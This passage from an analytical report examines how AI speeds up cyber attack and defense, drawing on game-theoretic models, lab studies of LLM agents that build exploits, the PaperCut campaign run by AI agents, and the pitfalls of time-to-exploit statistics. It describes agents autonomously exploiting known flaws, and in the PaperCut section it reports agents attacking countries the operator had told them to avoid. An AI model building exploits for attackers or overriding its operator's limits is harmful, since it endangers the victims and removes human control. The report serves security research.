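Bono's main result concerns defenders with many systems to protect, which the paper calls surfaces. Suppose a fixed team of analysts divides its attention equally among N surfaces, and a fraction γ of what it learns on each one helps on the others. The starting ratio is then

R = α × N/(δ₀ × s × (1 + γ × (N − 1)))

The table applies this formula to a defender for whom R is 0.5 with a single surface.

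| Number of surfaces | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The ratio rises in proportion to N if the analysts learn nothing from one surface about another, and does not depend on N if everything carries over. In this example, a defender who shares half of what it learns keeps R below 1 however many surfaces it has. The overall chance of a breach rises with N even at γ = 1, because the attacker has more places to try.

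Sharing solves a problem caused by analysts' limited attention. Bono also considers automated processing whose capacity grows with the number of surfaces. At the extreme, R stays at 0.5 in this example without any sharing. Defensive AI that reads every alert could therefore replace some of the sharing.

Bono extends the argument to many organisations without deriving it formally. One organisation's defenses partly push attackers towards others, so organisations spend too much on private defense. Shared warnings help everyone, but an organisation that shares one gets only part of the benefit, so organisations share too few.

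In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model attackers and defenders whose capabilities grow over time. Defenders have to succeed at detection again each time attackers become more capable, whereas removing a dangerous function protects against attackers at every level of capability. For example, a Zimbra administrator who uninstalls the optional monitoring component no longer has to race attackers over flaws in that component. The model's parameters are illustrative.

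### Patching rules that attackers can read

Security teams often choose a patching rule by testing it on past attacks. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this method, which it calls replay, can go wrong. Replay assumes that attackers would have built the same exploits under any rule, but a widely adopted rule changes which flaws stay open longest, and therefore which exploits are worth building.

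They compare two main rules for spending a limited patching budget. Under "evidence-first", the defender patches flaws already listed in a public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, such as CISA's. Under "score-first", the defender patches flaws in order of a published severity score. The attacker knows which rule the defender follows and builds an exploit only if the expected gain exceeds the cost.

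In their two-flaw example, flaw A is severe and affects 40 machines, but it has no official remedy, so it never enters the catalogue. Flaw B is half as severe, affects 100 machines and enters the catalogue once attackers exploit it. An attacker with an exploit for B would earn a further 229 from one for A under score-first, 341 under the old rule and 380 under evidence-first, where defenders neglect A. If an exploit costs 360, the attacker builds one for A only under evidence-first.

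| | Loss under evidence-first | Loss under score-first |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of attacks under the old rule (B only) | 575 | 651 |
| After the attacker responds | 955 (A and B) | 651 (B only) |

The old rule made attacks on A slightly unprofitable, so the past data contains none, and evidence-first looks better on that data as a result.

The same reversal appeared in larger simulations of 1,600 random cases with eight flaws each. At an intermediate cost of building exploits, evidence-first did better in replay by 3.0% of the loss under the old rule, but score-first did better by 4.7% once attackers responded. The ranking changed when attackers believed that about 43% of organisations had adopted the new rule (95% interval 32% to 54%).

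Cheaper exploits can also change which rule is best, whatever the method of testing. When severity scores were accurate, score-first did better at low exploit costs and evidence-first did better at high ones. If few flaws attract an exploit, waiting for evidence avoids wasted work, but if most do, the evidence comes too late to help. At one exploit cost, score-first won by 21% with exact scores, but evidence-first won by 13% with scores only slightly better than chance. AI that makes exploits cheaper would therefore strengthen the case for patching by severity, provided the scores are good.

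Predictions of which flaws attackers will exploit have a similar weakness. Jiang and colleagues trained a predictor on attacks under the old rule and then patched in order of its predictions. In replay, this gained 2.6% over score-first, but after attackers responded, the loss was 11.9% higher. Retraining after each round didn't solve the problem, because the predictor learned where attackers had just been and its new ranking drove them elsewhere, so good rounds alternated with bad ones. Averaging over past rounds reduced the swings. Multiplying the predicted probability by the severity score worked better still, with a 1.1% gain after attackers responded.

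A single company can still use replay to judge its own losses, because attackers hardly react to one company's habits. The problem arises with government directives and default settings that many organisations adopt together. Even then, modelling the attackers' response may help little. When 30% of organisations adopted a new rule and the designer could choose how to split the budget, allowing for the attackers' response reduced losses by 0.7%, below the 2% that Jiang and colleagues had set as the threshold for a meaningful effect.

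### How the four models compare

| Model | Who moves first | What AI changes | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and Chavan | Defender, then attacker | The price and productivity of search, and the prices of discovery and repair | Invented |
| *The Oracle's Gambit* | AI laboratory, then attacker and defender together each week | The chance of success at each step | Installation speed from industry data, success rates from a language model, costs chosen |
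| Bono | Neither, although one proof has the attacker lead | The strength of attacks and the effectiveness of defenses | No data |
| Jiang and colleagues | Defenders, then attacker | The cost of building an exploit | Synthetic, with two proportions from public records in one variant |

The order of moves affects what a defender should do with a faster tool. In the two models where the defender moves first, as with announced schedules in FlipIt, a defense deters only attackers who know about it. A company that secretly doubles its repair speed therefore shortens the time its systems stay compromised without deterring attacks. In Bono's simultaneous game, the attacker responds to the investment it expects. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the defender's advantage comes from having the better model first.

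None of the four models includes measurements of an attacker's costs. Majumdar and Chavan's threshold depends on the value of a compromise and the cost of searching for one, and Jiang and colleagues' reversal occurs only within a range of exploit costs. The models can therefore show that a response might reverse an AI advantage, but they can't be used to tell which side of a threshold a real company is on.

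They also assume that someone chooses the defense sensibly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points to companies that may not invest in defense at all, so that any investment by the attacker gives it an advantage. For a company that never adjusts its spending, the fixed-spending figures are the better guide. In the simple race, a fourfold cut in the attacker's price would raise the attacker's chance of winning from 20% to 60%, not 50%.

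## How much AI has sped up each step of attack and defense

Most of the speed-ups in the models so far are invented, and those in *The Oracle's Gambit* came from a language model's estimates. Measuring a real speed-up requires the time or cost of the same job with and without AI. Companies and laboratories have published many figures for jobs done with AI, but very few for the same jobs done without it.

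An attacker has to find a flaw, build a working exploit and reach targets. A defender has to find the flaw, triage the report (decide whether it is genuine and how urgent it is), write a fix, test it and install it. Most of the controlled evidence concerns building exploits and writing fixes, because they are the easiest steps to study in a laboratory.

### Building an exploit in the laboratory

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave an agent running GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them at an average cost of $8.80 per success. They assumed, without timing anyone, that a human expert would need half an hour per flaw at $50 an hour, or $25, which is about 2.8 times the agent's cost. This is one of the few published values of s_A that include a human figure. Without the descriptions, the agent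 exploited only 7% of the flaws, so the saving applied to flaws that someone else had already found and explained.

In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) ran a system of cooperating AI agents on 841 security flaws published in 2024 and 2025. It produced working exploits for 428 of them, for an average of $2.77 per flaw. They did not compare these results with human work. Harder jobs cost far more. The Mythos Preview tests, for example, cost about $12,500 per attempt.

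RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* provides the closest thing to a human baseline for exploit development time. The developers of the exploits in its private collection took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a fully working exploit.

### The PaperCut campaign

Many schools run PaperCut's print management software on their own servers. On 27 August 2026 the company issued emergency patches for two flaws, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. On 31 August an attacker began using AI agents running on a DeepSeek model to build exploits for the flaws. The security firm GreyNoise, which monitors attacks through a worldwide sensor network, published a timeline with times to the second. The intervals in the table are calculated from that timeline.

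| Event | Time since the attacker started work |
|---|---|
| First exploits built and under test | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| First break-in at a real target | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| Full control of that target's network | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| Start of the mass campaign | 17 hours 45 minutes |
| More than 223 systems compromised | 32 hours 27 minutes |
| Last recorded break-in, at least 440 systems in total | 49 hours |

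Dividing RAND's 22 days by the 3 hours 55 minutes gives a speed-up of about 135 times, which is almost certainly too high. RAND's exploit builders worked on unpublished flaws, while the PaperCut attacker had the vendor's advisory and patch and also searched for exploits that others had released. Nobody has timed a human team on the same job.

The PaperCut attacker broke into the first server four days after the patch, compared with six days for the 1998 mail program script. This elapsed time looks much less remarkable than the working time, because almost all of the four days had passed before the attacker began.

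The agents in this campaign compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds, a rate of about 1,500 an hour. But GreyNoise counted 78 in the first hour, and the average up to the last break-in that night was about 15 systems an hour. The 26-second figure reflects how fast the agents could work through a prepared list of targets, not their sustained speed.

After breaking in, the attacker still had to take full control of the network, and it did so at only 12 of the 395 organisations that GreyNoise identified. This took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise attributes the delays of several days at some victims to the attacker not acting. The agents stopped at least once to ask for permission to continue, and they attacked organisations in countries that the attacker had told them to avoid. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which draws on files from the attacker's own infrastructure,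 describes failures, repeated retries and interruptions by the user. The field case therefore includes human attention and wasted work, which the laboratory figures mostly leave out.

### Reaching targets

Attackers could reach exposed machines very quickly without AI. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that attackers find workloads with potential security problems within 90 seconds and start trying to exploit them within three minutes. Making that step ten times faster would save less than three minutes.

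AI seems to matter more here by reducing the number of people an attack needs. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) describes a small group, possibly one person, that broke into more than 600 firewalls in five weeks with commercial AI services. Amazon judged that this would otherwise have required a larger and more skilled team. The group got in through weak passwords and similar lapses, so the campaign is not evidence of how fast AI builds exploits. It is evidence of a lower k_A in FlipIt, but Amazon did not estimate how much lower.

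Attackers gain some of their speed by giving up stealth, which a single s_A leaves out. In November 2026 Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the tools traded stealth for speed and left noisy traces. Noise makes an exploit less stealthy, and in Axelrod and Iliev's model lower stealth favours waiting. Noise also shortens the defender's detection time, and so the attacker's stay.

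### Finding flaws

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Google said its discovery of the flaw may have prevented a large attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the attackers' mistakes probably interfered with their use of the exploit.

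Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes stylistic evidence, such as a made-up severity score and textbook-like notes in the code. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The case shows that AI can help attackers with zero-days, but it gives no value for s_A because none of these accounts gives the time or money the attackers spent.

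Attackers may have little need to speed up finding new flaws. Google researchers quoted in Greig (2026) think attackers may find it easier to use AI on flaws that are already public. For example, an autonomous research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Within seven days, five more groups had joined them.

The number of disclosures is the only broad indicator of how fast all searchers together find flaws. It rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. If AI caused all of that rise, it roughly doubled the rate of discovery in seven months. But that estimate of AI's effect is too low because searchers were already using AI in January. A handful of vendors also accounted for many of the disclosures, which may have nothing to do with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and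 Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery, which is consistent with the rise in disclosures.

### Finding first is not enough

The most detailed case of defenders finding a flaw first concerns PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In August 2026, an audit funded by OpenAI used an AI model to show that two flaws that had been in PHP's code for years were exploitable. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found them before attackers did. PHP's maintainers released the fixes on 21 October, 51 to 81 days after the audit, depending on its date in August.

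One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to record attacks logged an attempt to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix was released. Amazon does not know how the attacker got the information, and it did not say that the attacker used AI. Details of the flaws leaked before the planned announcement, and nobody knows whether the early attempts would have worked on a real system. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) gives the fullest account.

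After the announcement, attempts began within minutes, but working exploits took up to a week to appear. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours and millions by the end of the day, but by the next day nobody had tied any of them to a confirmed break-in. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts against its sensors by 28 October and only two successes, both on that day. Other attackers had got further by then, since Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls on the same date. Measuring s_A from the first attempt would therefore have overstated it badly.

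### Writing the fix

The best controlled evidence for defenders comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025. Teams built systems that found and repaired planted flaws in large open-source programs without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws across 70 challenges and patched 43 of them. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 of them.

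DARPA did not have human programmers repair the same flaws, so calculating a speed-up from the 45 minutes requires assuming how long a programmer would take. A full working day would imply an s_D of about 11 for this step, and two hours would imply less than 3. The competition also checked patches automatically, whereas a real maintainer has to decide whether a patch breaks something that the tests do not cover.

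Google DeepMind's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025) reports that CodeMender, a system that writes security fixes, contributed 72 to real projects in its first six months, some to programs with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every fix before submitting it. That averages 12 fixes a month, which a system that writes a patch in under an hour could produce in half a day. Google didn't report how the time was divided, but writing the code probably didn't limit the total.

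### Found but not fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

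This snapshot makes the maintainers look somewhat slower than they are, because a flaw reported last week counts as unfixed just like one reported in spring. Some maintainers may also have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Even with generous allowances for both, flaws are clearly being found faster than the later steps can handle them, as in the queueing models when arrivals exceed capacity.

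*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Microsoft owns the code and pays the people who repair it, whereas the flaws in Anthropic's ledger went to outside maintainers who had not asked for them. A well-staffed vendor can apparently raise its rate of fixes tenfold or more within a year or so, at least for a month.

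Installing 12 times as many fixes isn't 12 times harder, because Windows updates are cumulative and a single installation covers the whole month's flaws. But installation doesn't get any faster either, so an administrator with a 30-day maintenance cycle is exposed to more flaws for the same number of days.

There appear to be no published measurements of how much AI speeds up triage, testing or installation in ordinary organisations. The cases offer only hints. Mozilla could hardly have fixed 423 Firefox bugs in a month without quick triage, while thousands of Zimbra servers still lacked a patch a month after its release. Among the attackers' steps, only the speed-up in finding new flaws has not been measured.

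### Adding up the steps

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on a whole job of speeding up some of its steps:

Overall speed-up = total time before / sum of (each step's time / that step's speed-up)

Suppose a fix takes 40 days from the first report to the last installation, with 10 days for triage and patch writing and 30 for testing and installing. If AI makes triage and patch writing ten times as fast, they take 1 day instead of 10. The total drops to 31 days, so the overall speed-up is 40/31, or about 1.3. The table shows other possibilities for the same invented example.

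| Change | Triage and writing | Testing and installing | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 30 days | 40 days | 1 |
| Triage and writing 10 times as fast | 1 day | 30 days | 31 days | 1.3 |
| Triage and writing instant | 0 days | 30 days | 30 days | 1.3 |
| Testing and installing twice as fast | 10 days | 15 days | 25 days | 1.6 |
| Both the tenfold and the twofold change | 1 day | 15 days | 16 days | 2.5 |

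After the first tenfold improvement, better patch-writing models can save almost no more time. Doubling the speed of testing and installing patches saves more time than making every other step instant. It helps most when the defender has already automated the other steps, in which case it cuts the total from 31 days to 16.

The same arithmetic applies to attackers. If a human team would have needed four days to do what the PaperCut attacker did in just under four hours, that step became about 25 times as fast. But the attacker started four days after the patch, so the time from the patch to the first victim fell only from eight days to about 4.2, a 1.9-fold speed-up.

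However, the attacker's slow step, the four-day delay before anyone started, is much easier to remove than the defender's. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a system that built exploits from patches with no human involved. If such a system watched for new patches and began at once, the eight days in the example would become four hours, a speed-up of about 49. The defender's 30 days consist of compatibility tests, approvals and maintenance windows at thousands of separate organisations, and no single piece of software can remove them. This inference rests on an invented baseline and a few cases, but it suggests that overall s_A could rise sharply without further progress in exploit building.

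Amazon concluded from the PHP attacks that organisations should measure patch timelines in hours, because attackers now move too quickly for the customary 7-day and 30-day deadlines for critical flaws. In the 40-day example, that would mean cutting almost all of the time spent on testing and installing.

Defenders can sometimes bypass those steps. A firewall in front of a server can block a known attack before anyone patches the server, and the firewall's provider can switch on the same rule for all its customers. Cloudflare's firewall stopped the PaperCut attacker at one or more targets. Defiant, a company that protects over 5 million WordPress sites, had blocked more than 74,000 PHP attempts and probes by 22 October, with no confirmed compromises. The lack of compromises is limited evidence that the firewall worked, because nobody had confirmed one anywhere else by then either. Still, if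 a provider can switch on a rule within two days, its customers get some protection on day 2 instead of day 31.

Amdahl's law assumes that each step takes a fixed time, which is wrong when work is waiting in a queue. In the earlier queueing example, a team that could fix 10 flaws a month and received 8 took half a month per flaw, including the wait. If AI doubles the team's capacity to 20, the time falls to a twelfth of a month, a sixth of what it was. If arrivals also double to 16, the time falls only to a quarter of a month. If they rise to 19, each flaw takes a whole month, twice as long as before AI, even though the team's capacity has doubled.

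## What exploitation-window data measure

Field data rarely show how long each step of an attack or a fix takes. Researchers usually know only a few dates for each flaw, and they publish the interval between two of them. In the Zimbra case, the choice of dates changed that interval from 4 days to 52. Which flaws researchers count matters just as much.

### Mandiant's mean

Mandiant and its owner, Google, publish a mean time-to-exploit, measured from the patch's release. The mean covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a zero-day can count as a negative number.

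| Flaws from | Mean time-to-exploit | Zero-days among exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | – |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | about 76% |
| January–August 2026 | – | about 61% |

The security company Duo reported the first three means. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* reported the fourth, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reported the last two. The last two percentages were calculated from Google's monthly averages.

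The mean can fall because attackers exploit patched flaws sooner, or because zero-days make up more of the sample. When it fell from 44 to 32 days, Casey Charrier and Jared Semrau of Mandiant concluded that attackers had become faster, because the share of zero-days had barely moved. In the 2023 data, that share rose from 62% to 70%. If every zero-day counted as day 0, this rise alone would have cut the mean from 32 days to about 25. The effect would be larger if zero-days had negative values, but the rest of the drop to 5 days probably has other causes.

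The share of zero-days can also rise because researchers get better at detecting them. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives better detection and a higher success rate for attackers as possible reasons for the growth in zero-days in 2023.

Mandiant's 2023 sample had 138 flaws, 97 of them zero-days and 41 n-days. Attackers first exploited 12% of the n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. An organisation that installed all 41 patches within a week would have fixed about 29 of the flaws before the first attack. One that took a month would have fixed about 18 in time. The mean time to first exploitation that year was five days.

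Attackers first exploited only two of the 41 n-days in Mandiant's 2023 figures more than six months after disclosure, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years. This is some of the better evidence that attackers have become faster. Mandiant published the figures in October 2024, so if it kept counting until then, even a flaw from December 2023 had about nine months for a late attack to appear.

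### The 2026 update

Attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to counts that Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 30 September 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). The 141 were 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in those months. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

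The monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while the average for zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). By subtraction, n-days rose from 2.5 a month to 7, nearly three times as many. Zero-days therefore made up a smaller share of exploited flaws, although there were more of them.

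The count of 141 flaws will probably grow. Greig describes it as covering flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the eight months, so a flaw disclosed in late August was counted only if attackers exploited it within a few days.

Google's 0.23% is also hard to compare with other rates, because they seem to be based on different sets of disclosures. Google's rate implies about 61,000 disclosures of every severity. For 2025, the security firm Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives 0.8%, based on 146 exploited flaws, which implies about 18,000 disclosures. All 146 flaws score 7 to 10 on the standard ten-point severity scale, so Rapid7 presumably counted only disclosures in that range.

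Counts of exploited flaws differ as much as the rates do. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, combines the catalogues of exploited flaws kept by CISA, VulnCheck and several European bodies. It shows 674 new listings in the first eight months of 2026, nearly five times Google's 141. It counts a flaw in the year a catalogue first lists it, however old the flaw is, and its sources are probably broader than Google's.

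Zero Day Clock deliberately omits the share of disclosed flaws that are exploited. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the number of published records has grown partly for reasons unrelated to attackers or software quality. The exploited share can therefore fall when attacks have not changed. Some flaws appear in neither count, because cloud providers often fix flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number. Customers of those services have no patch to install, so there is no remediation time to measure.

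### Clocks that stop at a catalogue entry

Rapid7 also publishes intervals that start at disclosure. In the third quarter of 2026 it tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity. The average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days, and 71% of exploitation began within a week (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The three-day average may be a median, because a mean of three days would require the 29% exploited after the first week to average at most about ten days, assuming no flaw had a negative time.

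For 2025, Rapid7 (2026) used a different end point, the day CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) explains that the catalogue probably relies on a restricted set of trusted inputs, so a listing is strong evidence that attackers exploited the flaw, but some exploited flaws are missing. The catalogue also doesn't record whether a flaw was a zero-day.

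A flaw is normally listed as exploited only after its CVE record is published, so the interval from publication to listing is almost never negative. A zero-day that attackers had already used for three months can therefore have an interval of one day.

The date of the first known attack can also change. In September 2025 criminals sent extortion emails to companies that used Oracle's E-Business Suite, and Mandiant then found evidence of successful exploitation as early as August. Further investigation can only move the date of a first attack earlier, so recent estimates of time-to-exploit may change. Dates of public exploits are a poor substitute, because Mandiant found no consistent relation between the release of a public exploit and the first attack.

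### Ten exploited flaws

An example with invented times shows how much the counting rules matter. In one year, vendors disclose and patch 4,300 flaws, and attackers exploit ten of them (0.23%) by the end of the year. They first use seven as zero-days, 90, 30, 14, 7, 5, 3 and 1 days before the patch, and the other three as n-days, 5, 15 and 60 days after the patch. A catalogue lists each zero-day the day after its patch and each n-day six days after the first attack.

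| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to first attack | −7 days |
| Median time from patch to first attack | −4 days |
| Mean without the zero-day used 90 days early | +2 days |
| Mean for n-days only | +27 days |
| Mean time from patch to catalogue entry | +10.5 days |
| Mean if attackers later exploit two more of the flaws, on days 300 and 400 | +52.5 days |
| Exploited flaws under attack before the patch | 70% |
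| All flaws under attack by the end of the year | 0.23% |

All these results describe the same 4,300 flaws. The mean time-to-exploit of −7 days is negative only because of one unusual zero-day. The mean also leaves out the 4,290 flaws that nobody exploited, since they have no time-to-exploit. An owner who took a month to install all 4,300 patches would have been too late for nine flaws. For seven of those, even installing the patch immediately would not have beaten the first attack.

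The owner still has to worry about every flaw, because nobody knows in advance which nine will be exploited. "Not exploited" only means that nobody saw an attack.

A change in the mix of zero-days and n-days can also raise the mean time-to-exploit when no attacker has slowed down. In the example, zero-days average about −21 days and n-days about +27. If those averages stayed the same, the mean would be about −10 days with Google's 2025 share of zero-days, 76%, and about −3 days with the 2026 share, 61%. The mean could therefore rise by a week in a year when attackers were just as fast and exploited nearly three times as many n-days per month.

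### Why recent years look faster

The two late attacks in the example would come after the year's figures had been published, so the figures would leave them out. Figures for every recent year have this gap, which makes attackers look as if they are speeding up.

*N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, from the threat intelligence company Flashpoint, reports one of the steepest declines. In its data, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploitation fell from 745 days for 2020 to 44 days for 2025. The last column of the next table shows what the averages would be, calculated at the end of 2025, if attackers' behavior never changed. It assumes that they exploit 20 of each year's flaws on the day of disclosure and 20 more in every following twelve months, at an even pace.

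| Year | Flashpoint's average | Average for attackers who never change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 745 days | 852 days |
| 2021 | 518 days | 675 days |
| 2022 | 405 days | 500 days |
| 2023 | 296 days | 330 days |
| 2024 | 115 days | 170 days |
| 2025 | 44 days | 41 days |

The imaginary attackers produce almost the same drop in the average. They have had five or six years to exploit flaws from 2020, so late attacks raise that average, but at most a year to exploit flaws from 2025. By the end of 2030, the average for 2025 flaws would also be 852 days.

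The calculation assumes that Flashpoint assigns each flaw to the year it was disclosed, though this isn't stated in its table. Attackers may have become faster, but this series can't be used to separate that from the effect of missing late attacks. A fairer comparison would give flaws from every year the same follow-up period, for example by counting only attacks within 90 days of disclosure.

Flashpoint and Google also report different shares of zero-days and n-days among exploited flaws, but both can be right. N-days account for more than 80% of the exploited flaws Flashpoint has tracked over four years, while most of Google's are zero-days. Google takes the flaws of a given year and classifies each by when it was first attacked. Flashpoint's list probably includes many older flaws that attackers first exploited long after disclosure.

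### Figures that Mandiant did not publish

Secondary sources have confused these series. Claw Times attributes a time-to-exploit of 44 days to *M-Trends 2026*, but that report estimates −7 days for 2025. The 44-day figure for 2025 comes from Flashpoint. The mistake is easy to make because Mandiant reported a mean of 44 days for 2020 to early 2021.

Claw Times also compares the 44 days with an average of 74 days to fix a serious flaw, reported by the security firm Edgescan, and concludes that attackers are ahead. But the 44 days are counted to the first attack anywhere in the world, and most organisations are not the first victim, so the comparison doesn't show that attackers usually reach an organisation before it fixes the flaw.

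FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* attributes two more figures to *M-Trends 2026*: a median of 10 hours from disclosure to the first working exploit, and exploitation of 28.3% of disclosed flaws within 24 hours. The first cannot come from Mandiant's series, which reports the mean time to the first attack, not the median time to the first working exploit. The second is impossible as FoxxeLabs states it, because Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% in total of the flaws disclosed in 2026. It could make sense as a share of exploited flaws, like CrowdSec's figure of 36% within a day.

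### How long systems stay open

In a study published in October 2026, the credit rating company Moody's found that flaws attackers were known to exploit took a median of 87 days to patch, compared with 107 days for other flaws (Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data came from the security ratings firm Bitsight in February 2026 and covered flaws from the previous two years.

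The 87-day median seems to be measured from disclosure, since Poireault adds that half of the exploited flaws remain open three months after disclosure. It would therefore include any wait for the vendor's patch. If the median covers only completed fixes, it is too short, because the slowest fixes for recent flaws have not happened yet. Poireault's description suggests that Moody's also counted flaws that were still unfixed.

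The median remediation time is only 20 days shorter for flaws known to be exploited. Exploited flaws may be in products that are harder or easier to update than others, so this difference doesn't measure how organisations react to news of an attack. Moody's also warns that both attack and remediation times may have changed since February.

When the median time to patch is 87 days, the exact date of the first attack matters less than the headlines suggest. Suppose that organisations patch a constant share of the remaining vulnerable systems each day. This is a simplification, since real patching times are often heavy-tailed, and the figures that follow are calculated from it. An attacker who arrives 63 days after disclosure would find 61% of systems still open, and one who arrives after 5 days would find 96%. Arriving even earlier would add at most 4 percentage points. Faster patching does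 more to stop the many attackers who arrive much later. After 90 days, 49% of systems would still be open with a median of 87 days, and 24% if the median were half as long.

Some attackers start using a flaw only after it has been patched, even when others exploited it earlier. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server as a zero-day in 2025, so its time-to-exploit is negative. Three more groups started using it after the patches came out in late July, according to Help Net Security. Prompt patching would have protected an organisation against those three groups if it was not already compromised. A flaw in SAP's NetWeaver software had a similar history, with several espionage groups starting to exploit it after the April patch.

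Criminals often don't need new flaws. Flashpoint examined leaked chat logs in which the Black Basta ransomware group discussed 65 flaws, 54 of which were already on lists of exploited vulnerabilities. The time-to-exploit for such a flaw was set long before the group took an interest, and a potential victim's exposure depends on whether it has installed the patch.

A mean of −7 days can coexist with a long window because the mean describes only the first attack on the small number of flaws that attackers exploit. Most flaws have no known attack, and for many of the others, attackers reach most victims after a patch exists. A model that uses −7 days as the attacker's speed against a typical machine therefore uses the wrong quantity.

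### Dwell time

Time-to-exploit matters only for intrusions that begin with an exploit, which made up 32% of the 2025 cases in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in. Attackers also got in through voice phishing (phone calls that trick employees, 11%), earlier compromises (10%), and email phishing (6%).

Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days for 2025 was up from 11 days in 2024. The medians depended on who noticed the intruder:

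| Who detected the intrusion | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | about 9 days |
| An outsider, who notified it | 48% | 25 days |

Internal detection improved from 2024, when organisations detected 43% of intrusions themselves. The overall median still rose, because outside notifications took much longer than the 11 days they had taken the year before. Help Net Security attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who obtained jobs under false identities.

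Median dwell time can rise even when defenders are improving. Dwell time is recorded only once an intruder is found, so a company that starts finding old intruders adds long stays to the data. Suppose investigators find nine intruders who had been inside for 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 20 and 30 days, for a median of 10. With a better tool, they would also have found four who had been there for more than 200 days, and the median would have been 14.

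The start dates of some intrusions are also unknown. Kutscher reports that intruders using malware called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90. By the time these organisations find the intruder, the logs showing how and when it got in are gone. If investigators leave such cases out, or count from the oldest surviving log, dwell times look shorter than they were.

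Farhang and Grossklags calculated a mean of 198 days from older breach reports, but comparing it with the 14-day median does not show progress. A few very long stays raise a mean a great deal but hardly affect a median, and the two samples come from different kinds of report.

### The 22-second hand-off

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into computer systems and then pass the access to another group, which steals data or encrypts machines. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Treated as a speed-up, the drop is a factor of about 1,300.

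The 22 seconds are the time the first program takes to install the next one, not a measure of how fast anyone works. In 2022, a group that had broken in often had to find a buyer for its access, for example on an underground forum. Now, Kutscher explains, the first group often installs the second group's preferred malware or network tunnel during the initial infection. The groups agree on the division of work beforehand, and none of this requires AI.

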